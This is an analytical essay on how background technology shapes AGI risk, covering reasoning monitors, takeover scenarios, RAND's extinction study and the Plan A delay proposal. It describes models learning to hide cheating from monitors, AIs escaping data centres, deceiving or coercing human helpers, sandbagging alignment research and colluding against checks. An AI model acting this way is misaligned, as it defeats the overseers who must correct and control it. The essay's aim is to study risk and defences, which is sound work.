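Interpretability research could supply independent evidence by examining the calculations inside a model. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns in one of its models that correspond to concepts, and showed that strengthening one pattern changed what the model wrote about. In 2025 it began tracing how these patterns combine to produce an answer, but the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts tested. That year Anthropic also trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.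 Interpretability can help investigators, but it cannot yet show that a model has no dangerous goals.

It is easier to read what a model writes while it works on a problem. Chen and colleagues' monitor did this, and one agent had described its repeated submissions as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A written plan to cheat is very useful for monitoring, but only if models keep writing such plans down.

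Training can stop models from revealing misbehaviour in their written reasoning. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The same year, Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that the reinforcement learning then in use had not greatly reduced how well monitors could read models' reasoning. Later training might reduce it, and a model that reasoned in internal numbers instead of words would produce no written reasoning to monitor. Unlike most background technology, monitoring of models' reasoning could therefore be less effective when AGI arrives than it is today.

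### Better or worse collective judgement

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that AI could improve people's understanding of the world and their decisions before anything like superintelligence exists. People using the right systems would see their strategic situation more clearly than anyone can now and could avoid major mistakes. Cheap forecasts and better group discussion are early signs of this. Forethought also warns that AI built into platforms and institutions could manipulate people instead.

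Kokotajlo's 2020 list includes the opposite possibility, with entries for powerful persuasion tools and for a decline in society's ability to find the truth. One argument for this outcome is that people have more reason to pay for persuasion than for a better-informed public. A campaign can count the votes or donations it gains from persuasion, while the benefits of a better-informed public go to everyone. Forecasts also help only people who are willing to listen to them. Astral Codex Ten observes that clever people already repeat claims they could disprove by briefly asking an AI. Its author also rejected the forecasters' low odds for the treaty, which his own movement supports. He had reasons to doubt them on such an unusual question, but people can usually find reasons to doubt forecasts they dislike.

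The effect may differ between groups. According to one comment on a post by Lizka, who co-wrote the Forethought article, an authoritarian government could get the best tools first and use their strategic advice to make its power permanent. According to another, coordination tools could help a small group collude against everyone else. On present evidence, organisations that want accurate answers will probably make better judgements by the time AGI arrives, while public debate could improve or get worse.

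If AI argues more effectively for true claims than for false ones, cheap persuasion on every side should gradually make people's beliefs more accurate. Otherwise, the side that reaches more people will tend to win. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that accuracy made little difference supports the more pessimistic outcome, but each participant heard from only one persuader at a time. Researchers could test this better by letting people hear AIs on both sides for months and then checking their beliefs against known facts. To test whether AI forecasts help institutions, they could give forecasts to a random half of a group of officials and compare how both halves' decisions turned out.

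## How the available technology changes AI takeover scenarios

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over the world's future against the wishes of humans. Some scenarios require only computers and people willing to work for money. Others require millions of robots, or a technology that nobody has invented yet. The technology that exists when AGI arrives therefore affects which scenarios are possible, how fast they could happen and what might stop them.

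### Four ways AI could take control

Karnofsky argues in a Cold Takes post that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with each other. In his scenario, companies run huge numbers of human-level copies because this is profitable. The copies behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, because isolated attacks would fail. Most of them run in a few large data centres that people could shut down, so they need property where nobody can switch them off. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent it for them, or they could hide their activities on their developer's own servers. From there they could earn money, recruit more helpers and seize weapons and robots that people already use.

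Keeping human-level AI scarce would not necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky also considers a hardware overhang, in which chips are plentiful but only a few such AIs exist. A single escaped AI could rent or break into other computers and copy itself onto them, and few other AIs would be competing for those computers.

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an AI far more intelligent than people could soon do without human infrastructure if it had a reasonably good connection to the outside world. His usual example is molecular manufacturing. The AI would get an unwitting person to make the first simple molecular machines using ordinary commercial suppliers. Those machines would build better ones, and everyone might die at almost the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, since a superintelligence might think of something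 more effective. The AI would need almost no background technology beyond the internet and commercial laboratories.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people give the AI what it needs to take over. Agent-4, a misaligned AI, runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed and handles its developer's cybersecurity. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because its developer keeps giving it more responsibility. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Governments then let AI build and run a robot economy. Once the robots can sustain that economy without people, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

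People could also lose control without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. If AI did the same work more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose to those that did not. Workers would lose their wages and then their influence as customers. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies enriched by AI could lobby against limits on it. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, making replacement more likely.

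Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 20 years they are 81% richer, but their share of income has fallen to about 5%.

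*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war that cut off the supply of chips, for example, might halt the replacement of workers halfway. Such a war would also interrupt the other scenarios, except perhaps Yudkowsky's, in which the AI soon stops needing human factories.

| Scenario | Technology the AI needs | Where the technology comes from | How long the AI needs people |
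|---|---|---|---|
| Many human-level copies | Chips for a huge number of copies, then weapons and robots | People have already built much of it, and human allies supply more | Until it has secure sites and its own industry |
| Superintelligence with a decisive invention | Molecular machines or something equally powerful | The AI invents it | Only for the first steps |
| Robot economy in *AI 2027* | Robots and automated factories | Governments and companies let AI build them | Until the robots can maintain themselves, about two years |
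| Gradual disempowerment | AI and robots that are cheaper than workers | Companies and governments buy them | Less each year, perhaps over decades |

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thinks people will get only one chance to align a dangerously powerful AI, because a failure would kill everyone. He also thinks a careful developer could not stop at building a weak, safe system. He expects that two years after the leading developer has an AI that could destroy the world, five others will have one too. The careful developer would therefore have to use its AI to take a drastic step, known as a pivotal act, that stops all the others. Yudkowsky gives the example of destroying the world's graphics chips, though he says he does not advocate it.

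The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replied that this story leaves out what weaker AI will have done beforehand. His argument has four steps:

1. AI gets better at research gradually, and there is no special threshold at which it becomes able to improve itself.
2. People use weaker AI for research as soon as it helps, so research in every field speeds up before any AI can overpower humanity with an invention of its own.
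3. Aligned AIs work on alignment, demonstrate the dangers of misaligned AI, and use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively.
4. An AI powerful enough to defeat the world of today would therefore arrive in a different world, which might be able to resist it.

Free energy here means easy opportunities, such as unfixed security flaws, idle chips and profitable trades that nobody has made. An escaped AI would gain less from breaking into data centres if their owners had already fixed the flaws and were using all the chips for paid work. On this view, many small improvements could reduce the danger, and no single pivotal act would be necessary.

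Christiano thinks AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity to resist. He expects the world to become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of AI first having a large impact, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also agrees that people would be very unlikely to keep control if an extremely powerful misaligned AI were already running somewhere. But he disputes that such an AI could appear while the rest of the world still looked as it does now.

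### Whether weaker AI comes first

Events since 2022 mostly support Christiano on gradual progress. AI learned to break into small, weakly defended networks before it could attack well-defended systems, and testers measured its progress along the way. Protein folding also followed the order Christiano expects, because AlphaFold is narrow AI and biologists everywhere could use its results years before AGI. It does count against critics who, according to Yudkowsky's MIRI essay, used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. The essay says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, and the critics were clearly too confident.

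One comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) suggests that AI might improve gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, and then leap to superintelligence. Developers who hoped to build their defences with roughly human-level AI would then have to pause at that level long enough to use it, and competitive pressure might make that impossible.

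An AI might also hide what it can do. Christiano thinks it is unlikely to hide much, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and training would weed out any system that held back. By the time one AI could build molecular machines, he argues, an earlier AI would have done something only slightly less impressive. This reasoning is convincing for tasks with a clear measure of success, but weaker where people cannot tell how good the work could have been. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does most of its work as instructed but holds back on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose the AI, and on research that would lead to its replacement. Training would not easily correct that, because nobody knows what honest research would have found.

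### Whether defences would be ready in time

Weaker AI could invent a defence years before dangerous AI exists, and the defence could still come too late if it took too long to install. Let g be the time between the two inventions at the ordinary pace of AI progress, and d the ordinary time needed to install the defence. If AI progress speeds up by a factor s and installation by a factor r, the defence is ready only if

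g / s > d / r

The table uses invented figures of five years for g and two years for d.

| AI progress | Installation | Time available | Time needed | Defence is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | Ordinary pace | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years early |
| 2 times faster | Ordinary pace | 30 months | 24 months | 6 months early |
| 3 times faster | Ordinary pace | 20 months | 24 months | 4 months late |
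| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months late |
| 10 times faster | 5 times faster | 6 months | About 5 months | About 1 month early |

In this example, AI progress can speed up at most 2.5 times as much as installation does. METR's range for Anthropic's recent speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, already spans that limit. An intelligence explosion would far exceed the limit.

How much AI speeds up installation depends on the defence. A browser maker can send a security fix to a billion computers in days, and AI can write and test the fix. But hospitals with old equipment have to buy replacements, and AI does little to shorten a budget cycle or the rewiring of a building. Christiano's argument therefore applies better to software than to anything physical. If the transition takes months, as he thinks it might, AGI could arrive when excellent new defences have been designed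 but hardly any have been installed.

### Whether the earlier AIs could be trusted

The argument about free energy holds only if the AIs using it up are safe. Companies that fill their data centres with AI workers leave little room for an escaped AI. But if those workers are misaligned, the companies have built the population that Karnofsky describes. Karnofsky makes a similar objection to the idea that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. He writes that this might work against one rogue system, but not if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them.

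Such widespread misalignment is plausible because most AI workers would be copies of a few models. A fault that training put into a model would be in every copy, so even a million copies would not be independent guards. Models from different companies could also share faults, because developers use similar methods and data.

Christiano replies that a good system of checks would not have to rely on the AIs' goodwill. Developers could train one AI to find convincing objections to another's proposals and reward it for winning, whatever other goals it might have. AIs could defeat such checks only if they were willing to collude and training failed to produce an AI that exposed the others. Christiano says Yudkowsky moves between these two claims without establishing both. He adds that in most kinds of research, checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

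The evidence so far is mixed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, while others in the same situation refused to take part. The refusals did not stop the attack. A useful check must also alert someone who can act, and the agents must not be able to switch it off.

Christiano's reply is a good reason to think it much less likely that one AI will invent a decisive technology in a world otherwise like today's. It is less of a reason to lower estimates of the total risk of takeover. If weaker AI spreads through the economy first, there will be more computers, robots and authority for AI to use, so takeovers that rely on existing resources like these become more likely.

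### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The study assumed that an AI would try to kill everyone and examined whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. A disaster that left a few thousand survivors did not count as extinction, since they might eventually rebuild the population. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American).

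Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The team judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill about 99.99995%. The team thought a deliberately designed pathogen could come close to killing everyone it reached, but isolated communities would remain, and the AI would have to reach them too.

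An AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable by releasing a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. It would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors stopping it. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles.

The hypothesis therefore did not hold up completely. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but is not an absurd possibility. An AI would need four things:

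- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed

Vermeer argues against halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to RAND's study, AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself but could cause great devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

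The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could cause extinction at any later time. For example, Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three methods, although a superintelligence might choose one that nobody has thought of.

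The Observatory is right that extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover, so the RAND study is weak evidence about how likely a takeover is. The Observatory's historical example is less convincing. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, roughly seven times the share of the population killed in that example, and Britain did not surrender. Countries often surrender when they see no hope of winning and expect to survive under the victor. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them would have much less reason to do so.

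The RAND report, as the Observatory quotes it, says that capable robots would have to be common before an AI could carry out the biological scenario. The Observatory answers that an AI could hire or deceive people instead. This might work at first, but people would probably stop helping once they saw what was happening, and the AI would still need something to maintain its computers afterwards.

### The same AGI in three worlds

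Of the four things on RAND's list, only the objective depends mainly on how developers train the AI, and the other three depend heavily on background technology. Suppose the same misaligned AGI appears in three worlds with different technology. In each, it is as capable as the best human experts, its developer's cluster can run 350,000 copies of it, and its objective is to control the future.

One world is much like today's, with one or two million humanoid robots that do little useful work. Another has 500 million capable robots in mines, factories and power stations, but its computers and public health are no better protected than ours. The last has few robots, but software owners have fixed or replaced most of their vulnerable software, and countries have installed the biological defences described earlier.

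| What the AGI needs | World like today's | World rich in robots | World with strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of physical systems | Can hack weakly protected sites but needs people for most physical work | Can work directly through any robots it hacks | Can hack few systems, so people must give it access |
| Human help and secrecy | Many helpers for years | Few helpers for a short time | Many helpers for years, with fewer ways to coerce them |
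| Survival without people | Impossible until it has built an industry | Possible quickly if robots cover the whole supply chain | Impossible until it has built an industry |

#### A world like today's

Here the AGI could do great damage, and governments might struggle to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they needed to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought present capabilities were inadequate, and an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue AI had already spread that widely. They wanted better tools for analysing attacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis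 began.

If an AGI's attack brought down the power grid or drove away the people who repair its computers, the AGI would soon stop running. It would therefore do better to keep the economy working while it gained influence and waited for robots. It could earn money, recruit officials or persuade governments to build automated factories. This would take years, during which people might discover what it was doing.

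An AGI that depended on human workers would not need the consent of all of them. If it required 10 million, it would have to win over only one in every 360 of the world's workers. Those 10 million would rely on many more people for food, fuel and spare parts, but most of these people could do their ordinary jobs without knowing they were helping the AGI. Dictators, too, have always depended on the people they ruled. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues point out that this dependence has given people some influence over even the worst governments in history, and that those governments eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An AGI's dependence on people is therefore better protection against extinction than against loss of control.

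#### A world rich in robots

With 500 million robots, the AGI would no longer need years of human help. It could look for flaws in the software that controls the robots, or persuade the companies that run them to put it in charge. Workers could not stop it by refusing to cooperate, because machines would already be doing their jobs.

People would also depend on the robots. In a world like today's, a government could shut down suspicious data centres and accept the economic loss. If robots grew the food and ran the power stations, switching them all off could kill more people than the attack it was meant to stop. The AGI could exploit this by threatening to halt the robots, without using any as weapons.

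The AGI could do without people only if the robots could do everything it needed to survive. If they could run mines and power stations but not repair the machines that make chips, the AGI would still need a few thousand specialists. It would also have to control enough of the robots. Separate manufacturers, different software and switches that work without a network would make this harder. People could use the robots they still controlled to fight back or restore services.

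Christiano doubts that the number of robots would affect the timing much. He estimates that less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one with killer robots everywhere. The industrial evidence suggests a longer gap, since making a million robots a month seems more plausible two or three years after superintelligence than one year after. The extra time would matter most if people noticed the danger early.

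#### A world with strong defences

With better defences, the AGI would find it much harder to steal money, break out of its developer's computers or take over equipment. A threat to release a pathogen would be less frightening to a country with clean indoor air, stored respirators and fast vaccine production. Suppose the AGI has five independent routes to power and a 20% chance of success with each. If it can try them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If defences cut three of the chances to 5%, the total falls to

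1 − (0.8² × 0.95³) = 45%

This is a large improvement, but the two routes that the defences do not affect now account for most of the danger.

One of those routes is persuasion, since the AGI could still offer people money, good advice or power over their rivals. Another is authority that people give it willingly. In *AI 2027*, the developer has put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity, so Agent-4 does not have to defeat it. Stronger defences could even help an AGI in that position keep people out.

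Defences might also fail against a superintelligence with a new invention. The parts of an unfamiliar molecular machine, for example, might not resemble anything that DNA suppliers screen for. Screening could still slow the work if suppliers asked every customer to explain unusual orders.

Gradual disempowerment would continue almost unaffected, because it involves no break-in or attack. Companies would replace workers for the same reasons as before, and might do so sooner if they could buy robots that were very hard to hack.

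## How the order of arrival changes the transition, and whether it can be changed

A misaligned AGI could more easily take control of a world full of robots than of one with strong defences. If people could influence whether the robots or the defences come first, they could make the transition safer without changing AGI itself. Knowing which order to expect would also help them prepare.

### Three paths to AGI

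In December 2025, Forethought described three illustrative paths. In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and the world suddenly faces superintelligence. In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on larger and larger tasks in many industries, and research of every kind speeds up. Some people become enormously rich and many lose their jobs, but society also learns by trial and error to handle agents of roughly human ability before an intelligence explosion begins. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, mostly by working in the background of the platforms they already use.

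The table shows what each path implies for preparation. It also draws on Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same argument.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Institutions much like today's | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI is a major political issue, and governments may have fallen behind industry | Good uses for huge amounts of AI labour, and plans in case governments lose control to private groups |
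| Epistemics first | People with the right tools understand their situation far better than anyone can now | Ambitious coordination, and protection against AI assistants that mislead people |

Preparation that suits one path can be wasted on another. Someone who expects a silent explosion can leave most other problems to a world with superintelligent AI, as long as that AI is aligned. In a turbocharged economy, many of those problems would arrive before superintelligence, and people would have to deal with them while mass unemployment was changing who held power. Plans that need strong political support might become realistic in that economy, though they look hopeless on the silent path.

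Forethought argues that ignoring whatever comes before AGI, on the grounds that AGI matters most, is an implicit bet on something close to the silent path. It considers two beliefs that could justify this bet. One is that AGI will come too fast for other technologies to develop and spread. Forethought replies that today's AI already seems close to what some important changes require. It adds that technologies rarely advance in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be able to change a great deal.

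The other belief is that people who worry about AI can achieve the most on the silent path, because few others would be working on the problem. Forethought accepts that this could give them outsized influence, but finds most of the actions they propose underwhelming. It also sees an advantage in working on early changes, because only people alive before those changes can prepare for them, while later researchers can prepare for later ones with far more help from AI. Early changes are also easier to predict.

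The reply about speed is more convincing for software than for anything that needs factories or clinical trials.

### Robots or automated AI research

Forethought lists five factors for judging which of two changes will come first. The table applies them to robots that do most factory and construction work, and to AI that does AI research without people.

| Factor | Robots | Automated AI research |
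|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements | Dexterity and reliability in unfamiliar workplaces | Choosing research directions and judging results |
| Attention and investment | Growing quickly, especially in China | A stated goal of the richest AI companies |
| Time from working technology to changed world | Years, because factories and suppliers must expand | Perhaps months, because the developers are also the users |
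| Whether one makes the other likelier | Would do little for AI research | Would improve the software that controls robots |
| Deliberate effort to change the order | Governments could subsidise robots | Governments could agree to delay it |

AI research will probably be automated before most factory and construction work, unless governments deliberately hold it back. This would probably be true even if OpenAI missed its March 2028 target for an automated researcher by several years. The two kinds of work are most evenly matched on technical requirements, which neither robots nor AI agents yet meet. The other factors mostly favour AI research. Even if robot software became good enough tomorrow, factories would need years to build enough robots for most factory and construction work.

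### How much AI changes society before AGI

A turbocharged economy requires businesses to use AI widely, and most do not yet. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at that rate, adoption will follow an S-shaped curve, reaching half of US firms in a little over three years and 90% in about nine. On that path, AI would be common in American business but far from universal at the early date for AGI.

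Companies can also use AI without gaining much from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap to last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability changes the economy only after developers turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

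Forethought gives several reasons to expect faster change. About a billion people were using chatbots every week within roughly three years of ChatGPT's launch. Companies can add AI to products that people already have, as email providers did with spam filters. Some AI tools can reach many people through a few direct users. For example, a journalist who consults an AI forecaster can pass the result on to millions of readers. Smartphones and automatic translation both went from niche to everyday use in less than a decade.

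Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. The personal computer took about 20 years to spread through most jobs after it became invaluable for them, and AI has so far spread faster. AGI could also install itself and train the staff, although regulation could slow its spread. His median estimate for the time from AGI to superhuman AI is four years, so he expects superhuman AI to exist before ordinary AGI has finished spreading.

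Narrow AI might spread more slowly than this, because it would need more human help to fit into each workplace. In the earlier example, AI matches people at programming ten years before AGI and at office work seven years before. If AI then takes ten years to do half of the work in each field, it will be doing half of all programming when AGI arrives, but less than half of office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team about the long run, but much less about the next few years. Their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, concerns "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Both sides thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected that in early 2029 the world would still look basically as it did when they wrote, with people doing most jobs and AI perhaps still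 unable to book a flight reliably. Three members of the *AI 2027* team agreed only narrowly, since their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The two groups also expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Astra's 99.9% score suggests that this forecast may have been too cautious. Their prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 may also have been too cautious, since AI already solves research-level problems in mathematics. Neither result contradicts their jobs forecast, which depends on how reliable AI is outside tests.

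They also agreed that AI would be a "normal technology" until strong AGI, because people whose tasks AI took over could usually move to others. The *AI 2027* team added that this might stop being true somewhat before strong AGI if the last stages took a long time. If the joint forecast is right and AGI arrives in 2030, most people will notice fairly little change beforehand. If AGI arrives in 2050, even slow adoption will have had time to change most workplaces.

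### Putting protection first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and therefore the order in which they arrive.

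Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before molecular manufacturing. He argued that a superintelligence could help people control molecular machines, but not the other way round. In *Superintelligence* he distinguished state risks, which grow with the time the world spends in a dangerous condition, from step risks, which come from a transition. Nuclear weapons create a state risk, because each year brings another chance of war. Building superintelligence is mainly a step risk, which better preparation could reduce, but the state risks add up while people prepare.

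Let r be the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes, T the number of years people wait, and s the risk of building superintelligence after that wait. If a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers, the total risk is

1 − (1 − r)^T × (1 − s)

The table uses invented figures, in which s falls from 20% with no wait to 10% after ten years and 8% after 30.

| Yearly risk from other causes | No wait | 10-year wait | 30-year wait |
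|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 14% | 21% |
| 2% | 20% | 26% | 50% |

When other risks are small, waiting ten years nearly halves the danger, and waiting longer barely reduces it further. If those other risks are 2% a year, even a ten-year wait does more harm than good.

Protective technologies are worth having first because they can reduce both kinds of risk. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes the wait for AGI safer by obstructing terrorists, and it would also obstruct a misaligned AGI. This is compatible with Bostrom's preference, which concerns only dangerous technologies. It is harder to decide when technologies that both protect and threaten should arrive. Better biological design could speed up vaccine development and also help someone make a new pathogen, so whether it should come first depends on whether defenders or attackers would use it sooner.

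Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). It favours technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. Buterin also wants these defences to be decentralised, because an authority powerful enough to protect everyone could also dominate them.

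In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objected that the scenario gives its AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though by 2029 that world can cure cancer and upload minds, even in the pessimistic version. He accepted that many of his proposed defences would be unrealistic on a short timeline in the present world, but pointed out that the scenario is not set in the present world. He is right that defenders would have better technology too, but they would still need time to install it.

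### Protective work that could backfire or wait

Speeding up a protective technology changes the order only if it brings that technology forward by more than it brings AGI forward. Safety research has sometimes sped up AI development. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, which drew huge investment into the field.

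Forethought therefore suggests speeding up changes that are less central to progress towards superintelligence. Ultraviolet lamps and stored respirators fit well, but take years to deploy. Tools for better reasoning could spread faster, but a tool that helps a company judge evidence may also help it do AI research. *What's important in AI for epistemics* recommends showing such tools to AI companies and governments early. They will probably control the best models when transformative AI arrives, so they would be best placed to improve the tools, and their decisions would matter most.

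Verification technology is another candidate. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* proposes speeding up the development of lie detectors and privacy-preserving methods of auditing AI. Both could help inspectors find secret AI projects. But a dictator could also use a reliable lie detector to test officials' loyalty.

Some preparation might be better left to later AI. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do a hundred times as much research on a question before anyone needs the answer, research on it today is worth about half as much as it would be otherwise. At a 90% chance, it is worth about a tenth. This is a reason to put less effort into such questions now, but not to abandon them, because AI might improve at engineering long before it improves at strategy, or people might need the answer sooner than expected.

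The argument applies only to thinking. An AI that recommends stockpiling respirators in the middle of a pandemic is too late, however good its reasoning. Agreements to share power after AGI may also be possible only before an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with an imagined history in which the events of a century happen ten times as fast. In that history, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

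### Buying time with Plan A

The most detailed proposal for changing the order is Plan A, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in their scenario, but the United States and China agree to delay it, and it arrives in 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, outlines the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

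1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.
3. From the early 2030s, companies develop better AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human geniuses, and use this AI to work on alignment and other problems.
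5. Once they are confident that AI is aligned, they hand it limited authority, such as control of nuclear weapons, and later build superintelligence.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. That would replace something like Forethought's silent path with a turbocharged economy. In that scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and countries have to limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Other technologies also arrive before superintelligence. For example, *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037.

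The AI Futures Project does not recommend a much longer delay, because the agreement might collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely two. A country could also use its hidden chips to develop superintelligence, which the team expects would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI easier to build in secret, and other risks would accumulate, as Bostrom argues.

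A longer pause would make most sense if a technology that takes a long time to develop could greatly improve the outcome. One reader suggested using the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. One of the plan's authors replied under the AI Futures Project's announcement that a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. They expected more from better public debate, lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring.

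### What could go wrong with a delay

Plan A slows software but lets companies keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. If the agreement failed, the intelligence explosion could be about ten times faster than if there had never been an agreement. Kokotajlo himself says there might be ten or even a hundred times as much computing power by then. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the world's computing capacity would grow tenfold in two and a half years and a hundredfold in five.

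Software would accumulate too, as companies published new methods, including some that the agreement banned. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a country that broke the agreement could use all the banned methods almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion.

The plan's answer is for each country to destroy its new chips if the agreement ends, to keep them out of enemy hands. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Destroying the chips might remove the extra hardware, but not the published methods. The arrangement also gives each side a way to do the other huge economic damage, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling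 disputes before they cause such damage.

One contributor to the project prefers to restrict the supply of computing power while letting algorithms improve. The contributor thinks this could cause a delay of 15 to 30 years in many cases and would leave far less spare hardware if the agreement failed. But a breakthrough in algorithms could end the delay early, because developers would then need fewer chips.

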